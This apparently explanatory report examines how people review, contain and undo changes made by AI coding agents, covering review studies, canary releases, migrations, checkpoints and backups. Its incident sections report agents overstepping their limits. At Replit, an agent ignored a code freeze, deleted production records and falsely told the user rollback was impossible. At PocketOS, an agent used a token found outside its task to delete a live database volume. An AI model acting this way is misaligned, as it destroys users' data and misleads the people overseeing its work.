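| The whole record, with instructions to pick out useful evidence first | 27.83% |
| Only the user's and agent's messages | 29.03% |
| A list of questions, each linked to evidence in the record | 30.35% |

The whole record helped in only four of the six combinations. The useful parts were mixed in with long command outputs, abandoned code and mistaken assumptions, and the reviewers opened only about 10% of the text. Providing only the messages, without any tool calls or results, worked better than providing everything.

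The agent's messages help the reviewer because they show what the agent assumed. One task was to extend cattrs, a library that converts raw data into structured objects and lets developers substitute their own conversion functions. The agent wrote in a message that its new feature would still use those functions. From this message, the reviewer knew to test the feature with a function that always returned 999. The feature returned 1, so the agent's assumption was wrong.

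The list of questions helped most with serious faults. Of the 882 comments, 51 explained why an implementation had failed its task's tests. Average recall for these 51 rose from 22.90% with the diff and repository alone to 40.40% with the list. The list also raised the median cost of a review from between $0.36 and $0.56 across the six combinations to between $1.13 and $2.06, which is still cheap compared with a developer's time.

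These percentages do not measure how many bugs a person would catch. A model wrote the reference comments, and some may describe legitimate design differences rather than bugs. A similar procedure recovered 81% of the human comments on 100 pull requests that people had reviewed, which gives the method some support. But that procedure used the version the team eventually merged, which often shows what the reviewers asked for. The reviewers with only the diff and repository also did not receive the task description, so part of the gain from the record may come from knowing what the user wanted, which a human reviewer usually knows already.

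Luo and colleagues also did not count false alarms, which can use up the time that AI review is meant to save. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), which they cite, developers rejected 56.3% of the comments in 31,073 reviews by the AI tool CodeRabbit. Some of the rejected comments were correct but outside the scope of the change. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), which they also cite, examined 1.02 million pull requests and linked AI agents' involvement in review to faster decisions in some projects but not to better reviews.

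### Edits that the task did not need

A reviewer also has to read whatever the agent added beyond the task. Goel and colleagues measured these additions in 7,660 successful runs of Copilot's command-line agent with 18 models. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They called a block unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

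On SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench tasks, an average of 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in developers' patches. On the longer DeepSWE tasks, the figures were about 20% for agents and 21% for developers. So agents' code was on average at least as necessary as developers' code, even though the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines on SWE-bench Verified. Most of the extra edits on SWE-bench Verified were tests and documentation, while 58% of those on DeepSWE were code.

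The comparison depends on the tests, which may not cover everything a developer wanted. When Goel and colleagues also counted a unit as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, agents scored 4.5 percentage points lower than developers on SWE-bench Verified. That check favours developers because it uses their solution as the standard.

Reviewers cannot safely skip the unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, 89% of the unneeded units that the researchers checked changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error. In the online shop, an agent fixing the expiry check might also make the checkout ignore any date it cannot read. The tests could still pass, but a discount code with a mistyped date would never expire.

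Asking the agent to clean up its patch before review helps a little. When models had to justify each part of their patches or drop it, about two thirds of the code they dropped was unneeded, but they found only 35.5% of the unneeded code. Their cuts also broke 1.8% of the patches.

### Seeing a fault without finding its cause

Some developers skip the diff and judge an agent's work by trying the result. Wang and Wang (*The Observability Gap*, 2026) tested this with an agent that wrote code for Blender, a 3D graphics program. The scene had to contain a house, two or three trees and one or two cars, with nothing overlapping. A person looked only at the finished picture and told the agent what was wrong. The agent made ten attempts at each of three levels of detail in the instructions and never produced a fully correct scene.

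The agent's fixes brought back earlier failures. In one series, the agent's code checked each new object for collisions with everything in the scene, including the ground. Every tree and car touches the ground, so the program kept rejecting positions until it ran out of time, and the picture showed a house with nothing around it. After the person reported the missing objects, the agent rewrote the code to leave the house out of the check. The trees and cars appeared, but some overlapped the house. When the person reported the overlap, the agent put everything back into the check, and the objects disappeared again.

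The person described each picture accurately, but missing trees can have many causes. Wang and Wang then added one instruction about the code, to leave the ground out of the collision check, and the agent succeeded within three rounds in each of three new tests. That instruction gave the agent the solution to its hardest problem, so its success does not show that a reviewer who could read the code would have found the fault. The study covered one kind of task, one family of models and one person giving feedback.

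A pull request lets reviewers read the code, so they can catch mistakes that trying the product may miss. For example, someone who only tries the shop's checkout might report that discount codes expire too early, and the agent might add a few hours to every expiry date. That would look right until the clocks changed or the shop opened in another country. A reviewer who reads the three changed lines can ask which time zone each date uses, but may not get to that question before approving the change if it is 3,000 lines long.

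## Can a bad change be corrected after it is merged?

If the reviewer approves the discount-code change without asking about time zones, the error becomes part of the shop's main version. The team can revert the change in Git with a new commit that restores the old lines, but this corrects only the repository. Customers use the deployed version, so the speed of a correction depends mostly on how the team releases its software. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google's reliability engineers assume every new release may contain bugs. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, most incidents at the company begin with a new version of a program or its settings.

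### Ways to switch a change off

A canary release runs the new version on a small part of a service, called the canary, for a limited time. The rest of the service, called the control, keeps running the old version. Software compares the two, for example by the share of requests that fail. If the canary does clearly worse, the team sends its traffic back to the old version.

A staged rollout repeats the comparison with larger and larger groups. Google suggests looking only for obvious trouble, such as crashes, while the group is small, and adding less clear-cut measures later. With automatic rollback, the release software switches back to the old version when a measure passes a set limit. Switching is fastest if the team runs two complete copies of the service, because it then only has to redirect traffic from one to the other, but this takes twice as many machines.

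A feature flag is a setting that turns a particular piece of code on or off in a running program. The shop could deploy the new expiry check with its flag off, then turn it on for a few customers. Turning it off again takes seconds and doesn't affect anything else in the release. But if the agent also edited a function that the whole checkout uses and left that edit outside the flag, the edit stays active when the flag is off.

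| Method | What it can switch off | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Canary release | The new version, for the few users who have it | Data that version saved and messages it sent |
| Staged rollout | The new version, before it reaches the remaining groups | The same effects, for every group it has reached |
| Automatic rollback | A whole release, when a measure passes its limit | Any fault that the measures do not detect |
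| Feature flag | One piece of code | Changes outside the flag |
| Revert in Git | The changed lines in the repository | The deployed version, until the next deployment |

### How long a canary takes to find a fault

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests an hour and normally fails 0.1% of them. A new version doubles the error rate to 0.2%, and the team gives it 1% of the traffic as a canary. The canary handles 1,000 requests an hour, and about two fail instead of one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance after an hour.

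The team might want a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when the error rate has not changed, and an 80% chance of noticing when it has doubled. The control is so much larger than the canary that the calculation can take its error rate as known. The number of canary requests needed is then

n = (1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999) + 0.84 × √(0.002 × 0.998))² ÷ (0.002 − 0.001)² ≈ 9,900

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% that the team chose. The square roots represent the chance variation at each error rate, and the denominator is the difference the team wants to detect. At 1,000 requests an hour, the canary needs about ten hours. In that time the new version fails about 20 requests, compared with about ten for the old version, so the test causes about ten extra failures. A full release would cause about 100 extra failures every hour, or 1,000 over the same ten hours.

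That comparison slightly favors the canary, because the full release also produces evidence 100 times faster. It would handle 9,900 requests in six minutes, with the same ten extra failures. But nothing would still be running the old version, so the team would have to compare error rates before and after the release. Google warns against relying on such before-and-after comparisons because traffic changes with the hour and day of the week. The canary also gives people time to respond. If they take an hour to switch back after the alarm, the canary causes one more extra failure and the full release causes 100.

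Severe faults show up much sooner. In an example from Google, the new version fails 20% of its requests. A canary receiving 1,000 requests an hour would produce about three failures a minute, whereas the old version would produce one an hour. The team has to measure the two versions separately, because doubling the canary's error rate raises the rate for the whole service only from 0.1% to 0.101%.

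Frequent releases leave less time for each test. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, so a team that releases 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each. A 1% canary would handle about 1,200 requests in that time, short of the 9,900 needed, so the team would have to expose about a tenth of its traffic instead. Coding agents make this problem worse if they increase the number of changes. The team could combine several changes into one release and test it for longer, but then it has to find which change caused a fault, and a rollback removes the good changes along with the bad one.

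Adding measures also makes false alarms more likely, and Google suggests using no more than about a dozen. If each of 12 unrelated measures has a 2.5% chance of looking worse by accident, about 26% of harmless releases will set off at least one alarm. Software that checks the results every minute and stops at the first bad one will raise even more false alarms, unless the test allows for repeated checks. Google notes that operators may ignore or disable a canary process that gives unreliable results, much as developers did with permission prompts.

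### Faults that the error rate doesn't show

The time-zone error would probably pass a canary. When the checkout wrongly refuses a discount code, it still returns a working page, which the monitoring software counts as a success. The team could measure how often the checkout refuses codes, but that rate would change only during the few hours when the wrong expiry time matters, so a canary that ran in the morning could miss the error.

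Rare faults are also hard to catch. A fault that affects one order in 100,000 would appear in the 1% canary about once every 100 hours, and about once an hour after the full release. Other faults develop too slowly to show up during the canary. A program might use a little more memory each day until it fails after two weeks, or customers might gradually give up on a shop that has become slightly more annoying to use.

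Silent data corruption can spread beyond the canary because both versions usually share a database. If the new version saves a wrong price, the old version reads it and charges it to customers outside the canary. The control's figures may then worsen along with the canary's, so comparing the two may not reveal the problem. Google therefore recommends also checking both groups against fixed targets. Switching back to the old version stops the new one from saving more wrong prices, but the team still has to find and repair the existing ones, perhaps from a backup.

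Google calculates what a canary puts at risk by counting failed requests, and leaves out data leaks. If the new version shows one customer another customer's address, a small canary only limits how many people are affected.

Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). Some of the other incidents presumably had nothing to do with a release, so the estimate doesn't show what share of bad releases a canary catches.

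### Database changes that the old version cannot read

A team can return to the old version only if that version can still use the data. Suppose the shop decides to fix the time-zone problem properly, and an agent replaces the database column "expiry date", which holds a local date, with "expiry time", which holds an exact moment in universal time. If one release deletes the old column, the old version fails as soon as it tries to read it. Even a 1% canary would be dangerous, because the other 99% of the service would still be running the old version on the same database.

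Engineers avoid this by splitting the migration into steps that expand the database and later steps that contract it. For the discount codes, they would proceed as follows.

1. Add the "expiry time" column, let it be empty, and keep "expiry date". The old version ignores the new column.
2. Release a version that writes to both columns but still reads the old one.
3. Fill in the expiry time for all existing codes.
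4. Release a version that reads the new column and still writes to both.
5. When the team no longer expects to go back, release a version that doesn't use "expiry date", and then delete that column.

The old "expiry date" column stays complete and current through the fourth step, so every earlier version of the shop still works. If the team returns to the original version for a day, the codes created that day will have no expiry time, and somebody will have to fill in the missing times before the team tries again. In the contract step, the team deletes the old column, and the versions that depend on it no longer run.

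The method takes several releases, perhaps over weeks, to make a change that one pull request could make in an afternoon. An agent might well write the single pull request, since it does what was asked and can pass every test. The tests usually run one version of the code against a small test database, so they don't show what happens when two versions share the production database.

### When switching back doesn't work

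In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. The crashes grounded flights and left businesses struggling to regain access to their systems, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft outage hits customers’ email accounts* (2024). The update was a file of threat-detection data. CrowdStrike released it without first trying it on a small group of customers, which would have revealed a fault this severe almost at once. The company withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

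The software that stages a release can itself be faulty. Microsoft normally releases changes to five groups, called rings, over several days, starting with a test ring that holds no customer data. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an outage in which a defect in the release system sent a change to all the rings at once.

A staged release can also finish without revealing a fault. On 12 November 2026 many customers lost access to Microsoft 365, which includes the company's e-mail service, for almost a day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. According to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), the cause was a July update that had run worldwide without trouble for more than three months. Under heavy load, the defect used up a server's processor capacity and memory. The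 problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines.

Microsoft's final account, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the chat program Teams had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the service could normally have handled all three together. A canary could have caught the defect only if it had run under a similar combination of conditions.

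As servers failed, their traffic moved to healthy ones and overloaded those too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, said the company's usual rollback, staged releases and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change from months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the code's previous behaviour.

The outage also had effects that no update could reverse. It blocked chlorine warnings at a German theme park hotel, and 15 guests were injured, according to *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026). Microsoft says AI and agents did not cause the outage, but it is still relevant to agents' code because a team would use the same tools to withdraw a bad change, whoever wrote it.

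### Do AI-assisted changes fail more often?

The 2025 report from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, found that people who use AI more report higher delivery instability, which roughly means that more releases fail or need urgent repair. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that the link between AI use and the amount of software delivered had turned from negative to positive over the previous year, while the link with instability remained.

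According to the blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI uses a model in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. A team that releases 100 changes a month would go from five failures to six. If it also released 25% more changes, it would have 7.5 failures, a 50% increase. The model's figures are not measurements of agents' code, and the survey shows only a correlation. Teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways, such as how much risk they accept.

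Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, say that their employer, CloudKitchens, had not seen code quality fall as AI wrote more of its code, and they credit careful human inspection. The company still puts over 80% of its service releases through a canary, and Dauginis and Chen expect such checks to matter more if the trend towards AI-written code continues.

The cause of an individual outage is hard to establish, as a dispute over Amazon shows. Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. One of them kept customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI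 assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported that Amazon removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon confirms that AI played a part in one of the incidents, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and it blames systems that let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Amazon's denial concerns the recent outages and the briefing note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The claim that AI-assisted changes contributed to that longer pattern comes from a leaked document and remains unconfirmed.

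Reports also differ on Amazon's response. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, reports that internal documents described temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 critical systems. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts could be true if the extra steps applied to all engineers' changes.

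In an earlier case, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, failed in one region in December 2025. The Financial Times attributed the failure to AI. Amazon blamed access controls that someone had set up wrongly, and said the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It then required a colleague's review for access to live systems, which adds a check before an action but doesn't make the action easier to reverse. Neither dispute is a confirmed case of an agent's merged code causing an outage.

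### Security patches that cannot wait

Slow releases give a team time to notice a fault, but they also leave known security holes open for longer. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report on the US outages of November 2026. The discovery led to urgent calls to install updates, and some of that work caused outages.

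An internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency went offline on 17 November. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said it was one of the systems that had not come back up after staff patched the PHP flaws. The agency said only that the outage happened during scheduled routine maintenance, which doesn't confirm Clayton's explanation. The government said there was no sign that the month's outages were linked.

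Attackers can also use a security patch to find the flaw it fixes. Google reported in November that criminals were using AI to do this. Once a company publishes a patch, every machine still waiting for it becomes an easier target, so a rollout over several days carries a risk that an ordinary release doesn't. Rolling back is also riskier than usual, because it restores the flaw.

An urgent patch can still go through a short canary. A fault that breaks a fifth of all requests would show within minutes on 1% of the traffic, and a patch that stops machines from restarting would show on the first few machines, provided the team restarts them as part of the test. An hour-long canary would therefore catch the kind of failure Clayton described, though it would miss a doubled error rate or a slow memory fault. If the flaw being patched is in a feature the service can do without, the team can turn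 that feature off with a flag and test the patch for the usual time.

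## When do checkpoints and backups bring back what an agent destroyed?

Reverting a commit restores code but not a customer list that an agent has deleted from a database. Restoring the list requires a copy of the data from before the deletion, or enough information to rebuild it. Several kinds of software keep such copies automatically, but they differ in what they cover, how long they keep the copies, and whether an agent that can delete the original can also delete the copy.

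### How software keeps earlier states

Git stores the contents of every committed file in a folder inside the project. If an agent deletes one of these files, the developer can restore it from the last commit. Git has no copy of files that nobody committed, and it does not back up databases.

Copying a whole disk or database for every restore point would be slow, so many systems use copy-on-write snapshots. The storage system divides the data into blocks, and a snapshot records only which blocks made up the data at that moment. When a program later changes a block, the system writes the new version elsewhere and keeps the old one for the snapshot. If an agent changes one gigabyte of the online shop's 100-gigabyte database after a snapshot, the database and the snapshot together take up about 101 gigabytes, compared with 200 for the database and a full copy. But they share the other 99 gigabytes,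 so a failure of the underlying storage can destroy both.

A database branch works like a snapshot that programs can also write to. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains how Replit, a service that builds and hosts apps with an AI agent, uses branches from the database company Neon. If a user wants to see an app as it was three days ago, Replit has Neon create a branch of the database from that moment, loads the code from the matching Git commit and runs the old app on the branch. The user can try the old version without affecting the current data. If the user decides to go back for good, Replit makes the branch the app's main database. Neon keeps the database's address the same after a restore, so connected programs lose their connection only briefly.

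Point-in-time recovery relies on a log in which many databases record each change before applying it to the tables. The software loads an older full copy of the database and replays the log up to a chosen moment. If a shop's last full copy dates from midnight and an agent empties the orders table at noon, replaying the log to one second before noon recovers nearly all of the morning's orders. Someone has to work out when the deletion happened, because replaying the log too far deletes the orders again.

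Soft deletion hides an item and postpones its removal. If the shop's hosting company keeps deleted databases for 48 hours, the shop can restore one in full during that time without replaying a log. This works only if the agent used a deletion command that includes the delay. If an agent sets every price to zero, it hasn't deleted anything, so there is no hidden item to restore.

### What coding tools leave out of their checkpoints

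Checkpoints in coding tools cover less than a user might expect. The table compares five tools, using documentation from Anthropic, Cursor, Tabnine, Salesforce and Replit (*Checkpoints and Rollbacks*).

| Tool | When it saves a checkpoint | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Changes made by shell commands; most edits by subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) |
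| Cursor | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Edits the user makes by hand |
| Tabnine's command-line agent | When the agent calls a file-editing tool | Changes made by shell commands; earlier sessions |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | After each tool use, including commands | Presumably anything Git cannot store, such as a remote database |
| Replit Agent | At milestones, such as a finished feature | The production database, which holds the live app's data |

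The most important gap in Claude Code's checkpoints is that they don't cover changes made by shell commands, which agents often use to delete and move files. If an agent deletes an untracked password file with a shell command, neither rewinding nor Git can bring it back. Claude Code also skips files that the project reaches through certain kinds of links, but it warns the user when it does.

Saving one checkpoint per prompt also suits short exchanges better than long unattended runs. A developer who starts a five-hour run with one prompt has a single Claude Code checkpoint, from before the run began. Returning to it undoes all tracked edits, including the good ones, unless the agent or the developer committed some of the work to Git during the run. Claude Code keeps the file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session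 last saved one.

Tabnine saves checkpoints during the pause before a tool runs, so it saves none when users turn approvals off, which is when checkpoints would be most useful.

Cursor's cloud agents have no restore button. According to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, a thread on Cursor's forum, this is deliberate, because those agents change files on a remote machine rather than in the user's project folder. The user can still discard the agent's code changes by rejecting the pull request.

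### Replit and the rollback that supposedly didn't exist

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the business-software community SaaStr, was using Replit's agent to build an app for it. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing should change, and had repeated this to the agent eleven times in capital letters, but Replit's software did not enforce the freeze. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

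Lemkin had not realised that the development and live versions of the app used the same database. The agent made matters worse by telling him that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database.

Both statements were false. Replit had introduced rollback for code and data together two months earlier, and The Stack, a technology news site, reported that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature. Lemkin got the data back. SaaStr attributes the problem partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. A language model can answer confidently about a product it has no information about, and Lemkin at first believed this answer. If he had kept believing it, he might have let the history expire, since Neon typically kept it for up to seven days.

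The Stack doubted whether a quickly built experiment should be called "production", and noted that Lemkin had not published the full sequence of prompts. Replit did not dispute the deletion, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called unacceptable. He said the company had backups and a one-click restore.

Replit then separated development databases from production ones, kept the agent away from production by default, and gave it access to the documentation. The separation makes a similar accident less likely, but changes how a user would recover from one. In 2025 a checkpoint could restore the live data because the development and production versions of the app shared one database. The table shows the current arrangement, according to Replit.

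| Method | What it restores | Restore points | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Files, the development database and the agent's memory | Each checkpoint the agent created | Never changes the production database |
| Point-in-time recovery | The production database | Any second in the past seven days, by default | Users can shorten the period or switch it off |
| Scheduled backups | The production database | One a day, kept for 7 to 28 days | Users must turn them on; Replit skips them while an unused database is archived |

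Replit restores an app's production database separately from its checkpoints, so a user who expects one rollback to cover everything could easily restore the wrong part. To return a live app's code and data to the same moment, the user has to restore the production database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. Replit now restores the development database along with the files, but in May 2026 users had to tick a box to include it, according to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

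After a point-in-time restore on Replit, the user can go back further but cannot return to the later state, so choosing the wrong time can lose good data. Replit lets users view the tables as they were at an earlier time before restoring. A team that suspects an agent has leaked the database password should check the earlier tables before replacing the password, because earlier history may not be viewable afterwards.

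### PocketOS and the backups that disappeared with the data

PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, an agent in Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which reproduces a news report, the agent decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions.

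The volume held the live database, but the agent guessed that it belonged only to staging and deleted it in nine seconds. Railway's system required no confirmation. The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. The company resumed work from that copy and began to rebuild its customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

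More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* includes a message from PocketOS's founder, who had just heard of the recovery from Railway's chief executive.

The published accounts differ on whether the deletion erased the backups. According to the news report, Railway stored them inside the volume, so deleting the volume erased them. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" to the customer. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, even for customers who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab implies, but does not explicitly say, that the recovered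 data came from these. On either account, PocketOS could not reach a recent copy without Railway's help.

Railway already had soft deletion at the time. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But when a program sent the same instruction through the API (the interface for other software), which agents were likely to use, the volume was deleted immediately. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

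The new delay would probably have been enough for PocketOS, because its customers depended on the database and its founder knew about the deletion almost at once. It gives less protection to a database that people seldom use. A volume deleted at 5 p.m. on a Friday would be permanently lost at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

### A deleted volume and a dropped schema

Soon after the PocketOS recovery, another Railway customer, who ran a children's science education business, asked for the same kind of help. The business had lost its bookings, customer details and financial records, as docrocket-mad describes in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The command in the title deletes a schema (a named group of tables in a database) and everything in it. The customer does not mention an agent, but an agent with a database password could run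 the same command.

According to the answer pinned to the thread, this case differed from the one at PocketOS, where the agent had deleted the volume, which Railway manages and protects with its own safeguards. Here the volume was intact, and the database had worked normally by carrying out a valid command from an authorized user. Railway could not undo individual commands without a backup the customer had set up. The answer is unsigned and refers to Railway in the third person, so it may not have come from Railway's staff.

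An off-site copy of the whole volume, made before the command ran, would presumably have contained the missing tables. It is unclear from the answer whether Railway had no such copy, or had one and would not use it for this purpose. The customer could not find out and could not restore the copy without Railway's help. A hosting company that keeps backups against fire or hardware failure has not necessarily promised to repair its customers' mistakes.

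The customer had saved the database's files before restarting it, and was trying to extract the lost data from the log of changes when the thread closed. They also complained that Railway's article about PocketOS had made customers' protection sound wider than it was.

Soft deletion would let the online shop restore its whole database service within 48 hours of an agent deleting it. If the agent emptied the orders table instead, the shop would need point-in-time recovery or its own backup, even though the business might lose just as much.

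### What a useful copy requires

A backup has to be stored where the agent can't reach it, and keeping it in a separate place isn't always enough. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted working files, and *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) brought the story to the technology press. The post is no longer on Reddit, and the published details all appear to come from it. According to *«Я щось зламав»* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, the agent was supposed to rebuild a test copy of a project without touching the originals. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. While cleaning up, the agent followed them to the originals and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

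The project used Git, but the deletion also removed the stored contents Git needed to restore the files, so it could only list thousands of file names. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup. An up-to-date copy on GitHub would probably have survived this accident, since the agent was deleting files on one computer. It might not survive an agent that also has a token with permission to delete the repository. Backups might also fail if an agent can switch them off with the developer's account, which is another reason to keep powerful credentials away from agents.

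The copy also has to be kept until someone notices the mistake. Seven days of history is plenty if an agent empties the orders table, because customers will complain within minutes. It's too short if an agent writes wrong delivery addresses for customers who order once a month. If someone discovers that error on the tenth day, every saved state will already contain it. Keeping copies longer costs more, and returning to an older state discards more legitimate work.

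A copy is useful only if it can be restored, and the only way to be sure of that is to try restoring it. The Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* lost its finished second series in October 2026, weeks before the premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim from a newspaper's sources that an AI agent had deleted the edit from a production server. The broadcaster, TV4, denied this. Priestley (2026) reports in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 investigated and found that the cause was human error and no AI was involved.

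Regardless of who deleted the edit, TV4 says the backup failed. Editors could re-edit the series from the surviving raw footage, but the broadcaster had to postpone it to 2027. A test restore might have revealed the fault while the edit still existed. Database branches make such tests easy. For example, an online shop's team can open an earlier state of its database on a separate branch and check that last week's orders are there without disturbing the live shop.

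Finally, someone has to know that the copy exists and how to get it. Lemkin had a working rollback, but the agent told him he did not. PocketOS spent days rebuilding bookings that Railway could restore. A written recovery plan, kept where the agent cannot edit it, would help more than asking the agent, because the misunderstanding of the system that led it to cause the damage may also make its answer wrong.

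### When the agent starts the recovery

In all these cases people arranged the recovery, but an agent can also go back to a checkpoint by itself. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves the model's context and the files in its workspace each time the model makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier checkpoint and write a short note about what it has learned. The system restores the context and files together, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue.

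They tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. The run ended if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows results for GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Carry on from the current state | 62.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
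| AgentRewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the conversation without restoring the files produced worse results than never rewinding. The agent's context then no longer matched the files in its workspace. Claude Code's rewind menu offers this option, which is useful if the current code is good but could mislead the agent if it isn't. Removing the note also made results worse, probably because the agent repeated approaches that had already failed.

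In one task, an agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files without changing them. Six of the files were deliberately faulty, and a wrong setting made the cataloguing program overwrite them with valid images. One agent carried on and created new faulty files, but they did not match the originals. Another restarted from the beginning 26 times, which recovered the originals but lost its repairs to the library each time, and it never met all the requirements. An agent using AgentRewind returned to the moment just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and finished the task.

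Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and tried to rescue each one from the same point. The agent completed 15 of them with AgentRewind, compared with four when it only tried a different approach. The advantage was larger on long tasks. It was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, where the agent completed 83.1% compared with 78.7%. They set no limit on time or computing, so the completion rates do not show how much of either the extra attempts used.

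In the tests, the agent also got a reliable signal that it had failed, which ordinary work often lacks. The agent at PocketOS thought it was deleting a staging volume, so it had no reason to rewind until someone discovered the error. DAPLab's *StateFork give agents a rewind button* (2026) describes a tool that suits a more cautious approach, in which the agent takes a snapshot, tries one fix, restores the snapshot and tries another. But the agent still has to compare the results correctly.

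AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it could not have recovered PocketOS's volume and cannot undo a request to an outside service. It restores the results of steps before the chosen checkpoint from its log instead of running them again. But if a step after the checkpoint placed an order with a supplier, the agent may place it again unless its note mentions the first order.

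## Why does rollback get harder as time passes?

AgentRewind's agents worked in files that nobody else was using. A live shop keeps taking orders after an agent makes a mistake, so restoring an old copy of its database removes those orders along with the mistake.

Suppose an agent updates a shop's price list at 09:00 and misplaces the decimal point in one price out of ten, so that a $20 lamp costs $2. The shop takes 40 orders an hour, and nobody notices until 15:00. The team has a perfect copy of the database from 08:59. Restoring it would correct every price, but it would also erase the records of 240 orders that customers have paid for and the warehouse may already have packed.

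### The old state and the state that should hold now

Let S be the database at 08:59, a the agent's mistake, and u₁ to u₂₄₀ the later orders. As before, ∘ joins two changes and the one on the right happens first. The database at 15:00 is then

u₂₄₀ ∘ … ∘ u₁ ∘ a (S)

The saved copy contains S. The shop wants something closer to

u₂₄₀ ∘ … ∘ u₁ (S)

which is the morning's database with all the orders and without the mistake. At 09:01 the two are nearly the same, and every order widens the gap between them.

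Even the second formula is not quite right, because customers placed some of the orders in response to the mistake. A customer who bought ten lamps at $2 would probably not have bought them at $20. Somebody at the shop has to decide what that customer's order should be, because no copy of the database contains the answer.

| Method | What the team does | What happens to the 240 orders |
|---|---|---|
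| Full restore | Returns the whole database to 08:59 | They disappear, and staff re-enter them from payment records and e-mails |
| Selective repair | Copies only the wrong prices back from the saved copy | They stay, and staff correct those that used a wrong price |
| Forward correction | Leaves the old entries alone and adds new ones, such as a new price or a refund | They stay, with the corrections recorded beside them |

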